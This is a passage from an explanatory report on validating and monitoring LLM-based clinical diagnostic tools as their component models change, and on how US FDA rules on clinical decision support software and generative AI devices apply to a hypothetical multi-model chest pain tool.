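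The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians used AI Consult and others did not. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so if clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in 20 of every 100 visits, for example, those with it would make one in about 17.

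This supports the claim that a language model can improve clinicians' decisions, which neither DxO's simulation nor Brodeur's records could test. The researchers attribute the result partly to fitting the tool into the clinic's routine and to an active effort to get clinicians to use it. The same software might have achieved much less without that effort, so a hospital should count training and follow-up as part of what the study tested.

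The reviewers worked from the clinical record, and AI Consult also prompted clinicians to fix gaps in their notes. Fuller notes can make the same care look better, so the size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain, although better notes seem unlikely to explain all of it.

AI Consult also intervenes later than the chest pain tool. It comments on a plan the clinician in Nairobi has already formed, whereas the chest pain tool gives the emergency physician the answer "heart attack" before the physician has reached a conclusion. A benefit from AI Consult is therefore weak evidence that the chest pain tool would help, even if both used the same model.

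The 2025 study found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they were doing afterwards. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician decides, so the tool could have helped patients without the study detecting it. Measuring any benefit requires a trial designed around patients' recovery, which Penda set out to run next with PATH, a global health organisation.

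## Keeping a validation current when a component model changes

Suppose the hospital has tested the whole chest pain tool on its own patients and is satisfied with the results. Four months later, one of the three vendors updates its model. The tool's name and screen stay the same, and its developer has not changed any code, but nobody has tested the new combination of models that the night physician now relies on.

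### When a changed tool is still the same tool

When a component model changes, the tool becomes a different one for validation purposes, because the test results describe how particular model versions, prompts and a merging rule behaved together. The purchasing department still treats it as the same tool as long as the name and contract are the same. For a lawyer, much depends on the intended use, which has not changed.

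A practical rule is that a changed tool keeps its validation if somebody has shown that it performs no worse than before, within a margin agreed in advance, on the kind of patients it is meant for. No hospital could work under a stricter rule that made a tool unvalidated after any change, even a corrected spelling mistake in a prompt. The amount of evidence should depend on the change and on the harm a mistake could do. A spelling correction might need testing on a few dozen cases, and a new model on far more.

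However, small losses can add up. If a hospital accepts every update that lowers a tool's accuracy by no more than two percentage points from the previous version, five updates can reduce accuracy from 80% to 70% without any of them failing the check. Comparing each update with the original version would reveal the total loss. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends that manufacturers test a modified device against both the original and the last modified version.

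### Four ways a configuration changes

In a silent update, the vendor changes a model, or the filters and hidden instructions around it, but keeps selling the model under the same name. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, note that a hospital may not know when a vendor has updated a model's weights. If the tool's developer doesn't know either, nobody has a reason to run a test.

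A forced replacement happens when a vendor withdraws a model. The developer usually knows the date but cannot keep the old configuration, even if the successor does worse. Dropping the model instead would leave the chest pain tool with only two models, which cannot produce a majority when they disagree, so the developer would also need a new merging rule.

Developers decide when to edit a prompt and can easily reverse the change, but even an edit that looks trivial may matter. For example, an instruction to keep answers short could lead a model to drop less likely diagnoses from its list, including dangerous ones.

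Tests of the separate models would not detect a change to the merging rule, because the models themselves stay the same. In the earlier worked example, replacing the majority vote with a warning whenever any model mentioned dissection raised false alarms from about 7 to about 141 per 1,000 patients. A developer who has stored the models' replies to past cases can check a new voting rule by applying it to those replies, without querying any model again.

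### Counting the configurations

If each of the tool's three component models has three candidate versions, the tool has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible configurations. One is the configuration in use, six differ from it in one model, 12 in two models and eight in all three. A choice of two merging rules would double the total to 54, and a choice of two sets of prompts would double it again to 108.

The work of revalidation does not always grow in proportion to the number of model combinations. In a simple vote, each model answers independently, so the developer can run each of the nine model versions once on the test cases and work out the results of all 27 combinations from the stored answers. In a debate, each model's output depends on what the others have written, so each of the 27 combinations needs its own run. A tool that uses voting is therefore easier to keep validated, and a hospital should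 weigh this against any gain in accuracy from debate.

A developer who runs all 27 and keeps the best one also has to test it on new cases, because some of its lead will be due to chance and will not carry over to the hospital's patients.

### DxO on a newer model

DxO provides a rare published example of a model change in a tested tool. When Microsoft moved DxO from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 without changing the prompts or orchestration, the tool's score on the 304 hard cases rose from 83.2% to almost 87%. King and Nori argue that DxO's model-agnostic design makes it easier to audit and more resilient.

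The rerun shows that the five roles can work with a new model without anyone rewriting them. It gives much weaker support to the idea that a validation carries over, because the researchers learned the new score by running the cases again and nobody could have predicted it from the old one. GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5 without the panel, so the same upgrade would have improved a tool that used the panel and harmed one that didn't.

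The totals also don't show which individual cases changed. The rise is a net gain of about 11 cases. GPT-5.5 might have solved 11 more and missed none that were solved before, which would be hard to attribute to chance. Or it might have solved 26 more and missed 15 that were solved before, which chance could explain, and a hospital would want to know what those 15 had in common. If several were dissections, the higher score would not justify accepting the update.

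The DxO rerun also changed all five roles at once, because one model plays them all. In a three-vendor tool, an update usually changes only one of the three models. The new model might agree with the others more often, including when they are wrong, and we cannot tell from the DxO rerun how likely that is. We also cannot tell whether false alarms became more common, because the 304 cases include no healthy patients.

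### How many cases it takes to notice a decline

A test's power is its chance of detecting a change of a given size when the change is real. To compare two versions on separate groups of cases, a developer can estimate the number needed for each version with a standard formula:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new accuracy. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% therefore takes 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 cases per version. Few hospitals have a local test set close to that size.

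| Cases per version | Chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 13% |
| 300 | 31% |
| 500 | 47% |
| 1,090 | 80% |

If an update lowered a tool's accuracy by five percentage points, a hospital that tested 100 cases per version would miss the decline about seven times in eight. In a department that used the tool for 10,000 patients a year, that decline would mean 500 more wrong recommendations. A finding of "no significant difference" in a small test is therefore a poor reason to approve an update. A hospital should instead decide on the largest fall in accuracy it could accept and check whether the results rule out a larger one.

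Running both versions on the same cases reduces the number of cases needed, because it removes the variation between two separate groups. If the new version gets 10% of cases wrong that the old one got right, and 5% right that the old one got wrong, about 470 cases are enough to detect the same five-point fall. Detecting it takes more cases if the two versions disagree more often.

A single department sees too few cases of a rare disease to check whether a new version of the tool recognises it less often. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of dissections recognised requires roughly 200 dissections per version, if each version is tested on different patients. At the earlier assumed rate of one dissection per thousand chest pain patients, finding that many would take about 200,000 patients per version, so the developer would have to collect old cases from many hospitals.

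### Pinning, regression tests and silent running

Version pinning means requesting one exact version of a model, usually identified by a date, instead of whichever version the vendor currently offers under the model's general name. It is the simplest defence against unannounced updates, and a developer that does not pin its models cannot say with confidence which configuration it tested. But pinning lasts only until the vendor withdraws the version, and it may not cover filters that the vendor runs outside the model. A hospital or developer that downloads a model's weights can keep them indefinitely, though it has to run and secure the model itself.

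Pinning a model also preserves its faults. A tool whose model was pinned in January will miss a drug warning issued in June unless it looks the warning up. If the tool searches guidelines, its recommendations may change when the guidelines do, even though its models stay the same.

A regression test reruns a fixed set of cases after every change and compares the results with the earlier ones. Kellogg and colleagues recommend that hospitals keep a database of example inputs for all their uses of language models, to confirm failures and check that repairs have worked. For the chest pain tool, the set should include known dissections. If the updated tool misses a dissection it used to catch, the update should be blocked until somebody has investigated, whatever the average score. Each case needs several runs before and after the change, because even an unchanged model can give different answers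 to the same prompt.

Detecting that a model has changed takes far fewer cases than measuring whether it has got worse. A developer could run 30 cases every night and watch for a sudden shift in the answers. Kellogg and colleagues also suggest tracking the length, cost and speed of replies, which may also reveal a change. If replies become a third longer overnight, the tool may still be as accurate as before, but the developer has a reason to run the large test.

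A fixed test set becomes less useful with repeated use. If the developer keeps adjusting a prompt until the tool gets the test cases right, a good score mostly reflects those adjustments. The FDA recommends keeping test data separate from development data, and asks manufacturers how newer data will supplement or replace older data so that the results reflect current patients and care.

In silent running, which the FDA calls shadow deployment, the new configuration works on live cases but clinicians do not see its output. It processes the nurses' real notes, with their gaps and abbreviations, without affecting anyone's treatment. If the old and new versions run side by side, physicians can measure the difference in accuracy by reviewing only the patients on whom they disagree, because when the two give the same diagnosis, both are right or both are wrong. In the example with 470 cases, 15%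 would change from right to wrong or the reverse, so physicians would review about 70 cases, plus any in which the two versions gave different wrong diagnoses.

A department with 30 chest pain patients a day would collect 470 cases in about 16 days. The reviewers would still need the true diagnoses, which might take weeks of follow-up, and the hospital would pay for twice as many model calls. Silent running also cannot show how physicians would respond to a new version that, for instance, explains its answers more persuasively.

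### Change plans that the FDA approves in advance

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally needs new FDA authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets it get that authorisation in advance. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan. Congress wrote this into law in December 2022. The FDA issued its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024, and the current version (FDA, 2025) dates from August 2025.

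The plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance expected after it. The FDA advises manufacturers to include only a limited number of specific changes that they can test.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, including how users will learn of the change.
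- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance. If a change fails its evaluation and the manufacturer cannot resolve the problem, it has to record the failure and leave the change out. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling a device that is legally adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

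For the chest pain tool, a plan might allow the developer to replace one vendor's model with its next version while keeping the merging rule and the intended use. The protocol could require testing on 1,100 unseen cases and a separate set of 200 dissections, with limits on missed dissections and false alarms. The impact assessment could check whether the new model shares the other two models' mistakes more often than the old one did.

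Such a plan is awkward to apply when another company owns the model. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA's earlier work on AI largely concerned predictive or adaptive machine learning. The retraining part of a protocol, for example, suits a manufacturer that trains its own model. The chest pain tool's developer cannot describe how a vendor will train its next model, or be sure that the test cases will stay out of the training data. The developer can describe and test only what the whole tool does with that model.

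A plan also cannot usefully cover a silent update, because the manufacturer has to test a change before making it, and the vendor has already made this one. Pinning the model version is therefore close to a precondition. Even with pinning, the plan needs to cover the case where the vendor withdraws the old model and the new one has failed the test. The developer might fall back on two models and a merging rule that it has already tested, or switch the tool off.

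The FDA has not settled how to treat changes to a component model. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is not guidance and changes no policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency is considering a range of responses to model updates, from having the manufacturer only document the update in its own quality system to requiring FDA authorisation first. A change control plan is one possible route between them. The FDA also wants advice on how manufacturers should detect updates to another company's model.

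Another idea in the paper is a voluntary master file, in which a model's developer would give the FDA confidential information that device makers could refer to in their applications. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and device makers would still have to show that their products are safe and effective. For the chest pain tool, the most useful thing a developer could include would probably be a promise to announce updates and keep old versions available for a fixed period.

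### Monitoring abilities instead of tasks

Hospitals used to monitor AI one task at a time. A program that predicts sepsis, for instance, learns from one set of patients and performs worse as the patient population changes, so the hospital watches for that decline. Kellogg and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not apply to language models, which are not trained for a particular task in a particular population. Their performance may still vary between groups of patients, but less predictably.

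One proposal is capability-based monitoring, in which a hospital groups its uses of a model by the ability they share, such as summarising, translating or answering clinical questions, and looks for problems across each group. In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from recorded visits and write discharge instructions. Staff report missing information in each, but too rarely for anyone to notice a pattern. Pooling the reports reveals that the model leaves things out when the input exceeds a certain length, and shortening the input solves the problem for all three uses.

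Combining checks across tasks helps partly because it increases the sample size. To detect a rise in omissions from 2% to 4% with 80% power, a hospital needs about 1,140 checked documents from before the change and as many from after it. If staff check 400 documents a month for each of the three tasks, combining them provides a large enough sample in one month instead of nearly three.

Checking so many outputs by hand would be expensive, so Kellogg and colleagues suggest that a second language model screen them and people review those it flags. They also recommend checking related models when a weakness is found in one, because many are trained on similar material. That seems sensible given how often models share errors, but this similarity also weakens the screening. If the screening model shares a knowledge gap with the model it checks, it will miss the resulting errors and people will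 never review them. Kellogg and colleagues accept that the screening models need validation and regular checks of their own.

The proposal has not been trialled. How often to test and how large a change should trigger an alarm are still undecided, and many of the suggested measures depend on human reviewers. Pooling scores across tasks can also hide a problem confined to one task. If a model starts to miss dissections but still answers most clinical questions well, its overall score for clinical questions will barely change.

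Kellogg and colleagues expect hospitals to monitor each language model separately, which creates a further difficulty for tools that combine several. The chest pain tool would appear in the records of three models, but none of those records would cover a fault in its merging step. They say very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring, and a tool that could lead a physician to miss a torn aorta should count as very high-risk. Capability-based monitoring could give early warning that one of the tool's models has changed, but the hospital would still have to test the tool as a whole.

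### What hospitals are expected to do

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and health system group, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, voluntary guidance for hospitals, in September 2025. The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification to go with it, as 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification* reports.

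Before buying a tool, a hospital should ask how the vendor tested it for its intended use and whether the vendor will validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. During contract negotiations, they should discuss who will monitor the tool. After the purchase, the hospital should name the people responsible, test the tool regularly and compare its outputs with known results. Tools that inform clinical decisions need more frequent checks than those that handle paperwork.

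The most relevant advice on changing models is that hospitals and vendors should set up a channel for news of updates that might call for an unplanned performance check. For the chest pain tool, the hospital has a contract with the developer, which in turn has contracts with three model vendors. The developer may promise to report every model change, but it may not learn of a change unless the vendors have made it the same promise. The hospital should therefore ask to see what notice each vendor has agreed to give.

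Joint Commission and CHAI also advise hospitals to treat a major loss of performance after an update as a patient safety event. They say staff should record it in the hospital's incident system and, where appropriate, share it without identifying details through an independent body. Sharing could matter a great deal for rare failures, because a hospital that misses one dissection after an update has little basis for blaming the update. If ten hospitals report the same failure in the same month, they have good reason to suspect it.

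The guidance sets no minimum number of test cases and no size of decline in performance that should trigger action. A hospital that tests 50 cases a year and one that tests 1,000 after every update could both be following it, but only the second would have much chance of noticing a five-point decline.

### The FDA's work on real-world performance

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in use, including how to detect and respond to changes over time (summarised in Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). The August 2026 discussion paper goes further and raises the possibility of repeating benchmark tests at intervals, having clinicians review samples of a device's output, and monitoring for gradual decline.

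The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. There is a good case for this with tools built on other companies' models, since even an excellent test before sale describes a configuration that may be gone within a year. But this trade works only if the monitoring can detect a decline, and a single hospital's monitoring usually cannot do so for a rare disease. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, adds that the agency has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. She thinks the ideas for monitoring after sale may require new legal powers, and notes that the FDA is seeking advice on sample sizes.

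Comments closed on 19 October 2026. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies had submitted hundreds. MedTech Dive reported after the discussion paper came out that no medical device on the American market yet used generative AI in a regulated way, so there is little direct experience to draw on.

In November, the patient safety organisation ECRI said it would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for American hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate devices after installation. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advised buyers to decide how they would notice a failure and who has the authority to switch a device off. For the chest pain tool, that person has to be reachable at night,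 and the physicians must be able to manage without the tool. Kellogg and colleagues warn that staff who rely on a model may lose the skills they need when it is switched off, and recommend regular practice without AI.

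## When United States law treats diagnostic software as a medical device

Most of the FDA's rules, including those on change control plans, apply only to medical devices. Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device in 2016, and the FDA revised its interpretation of that exemption in January 2026. The hospital with the chest pain tool needs to know whether the tool counts as a device, because that determines whether the FDA has to examine it before anyone can sell it.

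### What device status brings

Unless a device carries little risk, its manufacturer usually needs the FDA's permission to sell it. A common route is the 510(k) notification, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Other duties continue after the sale. In its clearance letter for UpDoc, an app that helps people with diabetes adjust their insulin, the FDA (2025) lists registration, truthful labelling, reports of adverse events, and a quality system for controlling design changes and correcting faults.

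A developer whose software falls outside the definition of a medical device has none of these duties. If its tool misses a dissection at each of five hospitals, device law does not require the developer to report the misses to the FDA, and the hospitals may never learn of one another's cases.

However, the FDA can clear software without clinical studies. Its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The agency relied on the app's equivalence to an older insulin calculator, its software documentation and its usability tests. The FDA would probably ask for more evidence for a tool that names diagnoses, but clearance would still not show that physicians make better decisions with it.

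Some products are legally devices, but the FDA has announced that it does not intend to apply the device requirements to them. This policy is called enforcement discretion. Hospitals that use these products get no more FDA review than they would with exempt software. Developers have less security than they would with exempt software, because the FDA can withdraw the policy without congressional approval.

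### The four criteria

The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current interpretation of it, and a consultancy has transcribed the full text in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The guidance does not bind anyone, but developers follow it closely because it describes which products the FDA means to regulate. Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

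1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as guidelines and published studies.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
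4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The first two criteria concern what goes into the software. A radiologist's written report and a single blood pressure reading are medical information, whereas a scan is an image and a continuous glucose monitor produces a pattern. The FDA accepts that there is a continuum between information and patterns. In its examples, software that interprets a patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for fluids can be exempt. Software that estimates the size of a heart attack from repeated troponin tests (a blood marker of heart damage) over 24 hours is a device, partly because the FDA regards the repeated results as a pattern.

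Under the third criterion, the FDA accepts software that lists possible diagnoses or treatments, even if it ranks them. Software fails the criterion if it gives a specific diagnosis or directive, or if its maker intends it to replace the professional's judgement.

"Independent review" in the fourth criterion means that the developer designed the software so that physicians can review the basis for its recommendations. The criterion does not require evidence that physicians do so, or that they notice errors when they do. The FDA says only that some developers may need usability tests to check whether their design meets the criterion.

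### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued the new guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace its 2022 version, and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, presented it as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Yet the guidance does not address AI as a separate topic. It uses the phrase "AI/ML techniques" once, in a list of methods a developer might describe to users, and none of its examples is a tool built on language models.

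The FDA did not ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. On 7 January the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Sheppard Mullin, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026). Developers therefore lost a published source of advice on validation in the same week that the FDA relaxed its view of which tools it would review. The version reissued on 29 January still lists the withdrawn guidance among the FDA's existing policies, presumably by mistake.

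The largest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation, which the FDA said in 2022 was a device because it did not offer a list of options. Covington, a law firm, points out that this seemed to oblige developers to list alternatives even when only one option made clinical sense. The FDA now says it will use enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

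Lawyers disagree about what this change means. Cooley's lawyers write in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that software with a single recommendation can now count as exempt. Gonzalez and Newberger read the change more narrowly, and the text supports them. A specific diagnosis still fails the third criterion, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the consequences. Gonzalez and Newberger cannot see why the agency did not reinterpret the criterion instead, but they note that this approach leaves it free to change its mind.

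The FDA treated risk scores similarly. In 2022 it held that software failed the third criterion if it gave the probability of a specific disease. The agency has deleted that statement and now gives examples of scores it does not plan to regulate, such as one that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same software would need review if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. Another unregulated example predicts deaths within 90 days of a lung transplant, so the cut-off seems to lie between a day and three months. These examples concern future events, and it is less clear how the FDA would treat software that showed an 8% chance that a patient has a dissection now.

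The FDA moved time-critical decisions and automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth. It reasons that a professional who has to act urgently is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation and is more likely to over-rely on it. Software has to meet all four criteria to be exempt, so the move should make little practical difference, as Covington concludes and Gonzalez and Newberger also conclude. In several examples, the FDA still says that urgent tools fail "Criterion 3 or 4". Sheppard Mullin, however, treats the change to the third criterion as an expansion of the exemption.

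According to the National Law Review, the FDA has not defined "time-critical", a term that could cover many kinds of care. Cooley observes that the agency cites only one paper on automation bias, from a 2004 aerospace conference. More recent research on how clinicians respond to wrong advice would be a better basis for the rule.

### The chest pain tool under the criteria

The tool in the emergency department almost certainly counts as a device. It passes the first criterion because its models take only the nurse's notes as input, and it probably passes the second because those notes are medical information.

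These tools may not meet the second condition because their models also draw on the text they were trained on. The FDA expects medical information from outside the patient's record to come from sources verified as accurate and reliable. It also says that a tool remains under its oversight if it generates a specific diagnosis from information that cannot be traced to well-understood and accepted sources. The guidance does not explain whether a model's training data counts as such information. A tool that looks up guidelines and answers from them has a stronger case for meeting the condition than one that relies only on its training data.

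The tool fails the third criterion because it shows only one diagnosis, "heart attack". Enforcement discretion is unlikely to help, because the FDA's closest example allows a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", and here one of the tool's models returned "aortic dissection". A single-model panel might not have produced this warning. Since models tend to settle on a diagnosis too early, a developer who relies on the model to determine when the alternatives are improbable will show single answers too often.

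The tool also fails the fourth criterion, because the physician has to decide within minutes. Replacing "heart attack" with a ranked list that included dissection would satisfy the third criterion but not the fourth. The FDA's examples include software that looks for a possible heart attack using blood test results and the written report of a heart tracing. The agency calls it a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports time-critical decisions.

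The exemption matters more in an ordinary clinic. Suppose the same developer sells a version for patients whose chest discomfort has come and gone for months. The software reads the written record and gives the physician a ranked list, with an explanation for each entry. The table starts from this version and changes one fact at a time.

| Version | Criterion it fails | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
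| Clinic version as described | None, if the physician can review the basis | Exempt |
| It also reads the heart tracing | First and second | Device |
| The patient uses it directly | Third | Device |
| It shows one answer instead of a list | Third | Device, but without enforcement if the alternatives are highly improbable |
| The physician has to act at once | Fourth, and perhaps third | Device |

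The heart tracing matters because its waveform counts as a pattern. If a cardiologist reads the tracing first and writes "no abnormal rhythm", the tool can use that sentence and stay exempt. A developer could therefore lose the exemption by having a model analyze the original tracing, even if this made the tool more accurate. The rule still makes some sense, because the physician can check a written finding more easily than a model's interpretation of a waveform.

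Direct use by patients is enough to make the tool a device because the third criterion covers only recommendations to professionals. The FDA might still decline to enforce the rules under one of its other policies. General-purpose chatbots do not currently fall under the agency's oversight, according to MedTech Dive. The law treats the two differently because their intended uses differ, even though a man with chest discomfort could type the same symptoms into a chatbot and get much the same answer, perhaps from one of the same models.

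Relying on intended use also leaves a gap in the rule on urgency. The developer could label the clinic version as unsuitable for emergencies, but an emergency physician could still paste in the notes of a man with sudden chest pain. A hospital that buys an exempt tool should decide where staff may use it and, if possible, block it elsewhere.

### The basis of a merged recommendation

Whether the clinic version counts as a medical device depends on whether its physician can review the basis of a recommendation. Suppose two models attribute a man's discomfort to acid reflux and the third to angina, which is pain from reduced blood flow to the heart. The developer has replaced the vote with a fourth model call, which reads the three answers and ranks reflux first. The physician could reasonably ask to see four things.

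The sources are the most familiar of these. One of the FDA's examples of an exempt tool suggests treatments for kidney failure, identifies the guidelines it uses and shows how the patient's details match their criteria. A physician can check that match without trusting the software. That tool applies the guidelines, but a language model may answer from what it learned in training and then cite a guideline that happens to agree. Guidelines on reflux and angina also may not show which condition this man has.

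Each model's reasoning is more specific to the patient. If the third model suggested angina because the man's discomfort comes on when he climbs stairs, the physician can ask him about that. The FDA recommends showing how the software applied its logic to the individual patient, which favours including each model's reasoning. However, a model's explanation is also text it generated, and it may leave out what actually produced the answer. Reading three explanations and a fourth that judges them also takes time, and the FDA warns against overloading users with information.

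A single line on the screen, "Two models chose reflux and one chose angina," shows the physician that the case is open to doubt, and the FDA recommends showing what is known and unknown about the patient. But the vote is a weak basis for the software's recommendation because a count contains no medical reason that anyone could review. The count also did not decide the outcome here, since the merging model could choose the minority diagnosis.

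Validation data do not depend on a model's explanation of itself. The FDA recommends that developers describe their clinical studies so that physicians can judge how well the software is likely to work for their patients. But if a tool is right in 85% of cases, a physician cannot tell from that figure whether it is wrong about a particular patient. The figures also apply only to the configuration that was tested, which the developer may since have changed.

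The FDA's recommendations cover the sources, the application to the patient and the validation results, so supplying only one of these is not enough. The FDA has not published an answer on whether a multi-model tool could supply all three, so the question is open to dispute.

The case for exemption starts from the wording of the Act, which requires that the physician be able to review the basis for a recommendation, not the computation behind it. Physicians check a colleague's suggestion against the findings and the literature, without knowing how the colleague arrived at it. A screen that listed the man's relevant symptoms, linked them to current guidelines and reported the third model's objection would let them do the same. The FDA also asks only for a summary of the general approach, and its mention of "AI/ML techniques" there suggests that it does not automatically rule out learned models.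 Developers may also use other methods if they make independent review possible.

The argument that a tool combining several models is a device relies on the FDA's own examples. One describes software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. Although the decision is not urgent and the physician has time to study the evidence, the FDA calls the software a device because the physician cannot learn enough about the inputs, the independence of the test data or the variables that influenced the recommendation. A developer that builds on three vendors' models would struggle to provide this information, since it probably does not know what data the vendors used for training. It also cannot say with confidence why the merging model ranked reflux above other diagnoses. On this view, the physician can review a plausible justification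 but not the actual basis for the recommendation.

The second argument is stronger for a tool that shows only its merged answer, because the physician cannot learn that a model disagreed. The first argument seems at least as good for a tool that displays the evidence and the disagreement, since the physician could use them to reach a decision without giving the ranking any weight. That would satisfy the purpose of the criterion, but a cautious developer would ask the FDA before relying on that argument.

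### Supporters and critics

Makary argued that regulation should move "at Silicon Valley speed". Sheppard Mullin's lawyers welcome the revised guidance because they expect it to help companies bring products to market faster and at lower cost, and to make them easier for investors to assess. Another argument for revision was that the 2022 guidance went further than the statute. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* notes that Senator Bill Cassidy made this complaint in April 2024 and that the new version has not provoked a comparable backlash.

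Covington's lawyers think the changes since the 2022 guidance include useful clarifications but are not fundamental deregulation. The chest pain tool is consistent with that view, since it was a device under the 2022 guidance and still is one.

The critics worry about tools for less urgent decisions. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software. But they ask whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, because software that gives physicians risk scores or likely diagnoses could harm patients without proper validation. Others think the oversight of AI was always too narrow. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health.

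The developer is normally the first to judge whether its product meets the four criteria, and it has a financial interest in the answer. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by handling administrative work or following established guidelines. Her comment gives some support to the fear that unreviewed tools will spread, but it is not evidence that they are harming patients. Such harm could be hard to detect without a duty to report adverse events.

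As a safeguard, the Act lets the health secretary remove the exemption from a software function that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must give notice and allow time for comment before issuing a formal order, so this power is better suited to known dangers than to those nobody has yet measured.

### What the FDA has discussed and authorised

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, has held two meetings on generative AI devices, in November 2024 and November 2025. The second was about mental health. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From The Digital Health Advisory Committee On AI Considerations*, experts wanted the agency to distinguish products that people buy for themselves from prescription devices used under a clinician's supervision, and to draw a clearer boundary between medical devices and wellness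 products. At the same meeting, William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University warned that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

The August 2026 discussion paper came out of this work. It proposes rating the risk of a generative AI function on two scales. The first runs from giving information to acting without a human, and the second measures the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The chest pain tool would score somewhere in the middle of the first scale, since it names a disease but leaves treatment to the physician, and very high on the second.

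The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices does not explain which generative AI functions count as devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this a critical question for many developers and notes that the agency has not linked the two scales to its existing risk classes. The FDA does make clear that manufacturers must evaluate the finished device, not just the model inside it. For a multi-model tool, that would include the orchestrator and the merging step.

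The paper also describes a "competency-based assessment" that the FDA is considering, modelled on how physicians take exams, work under supervision and face public reporting. The FDA expects that a generative AI device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test. It also asks whether agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps on their own, need extra evaluation. An orchestrator that chose and ordered tests by itself, as Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator does in simulation, would probably count as agentic.

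RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments on the paper. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but insists that "device" should not cover software outside the legal definition. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance because, they argue, developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. These positions could conflict over a tool like the clinic version. If it is exempt, the FDA cannot use device rules to hold its developer responsible.

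The US health department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. That seems to conflict with a June 2026 announcement by UpDoc's maker. According to McGuireWoods, the company announced clearance of what it described as the first medical software with patient-facing language models.

The two statements may differ only in what they count. The FDA cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025, about 12 weeks after receiving the application. Patients can report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or chat, but fixed rules calculate the insulin dose from a clinician's plan. The FDA's decision summary does not mention a language model. In its own summary, which the FDA published with the clearance letter, the company writes that UpDoc "does not interpret or diagnose symptoms". Even if UpDoc counts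 as a generative AI device, it is not a precedent for a tool that makes diagnoses.

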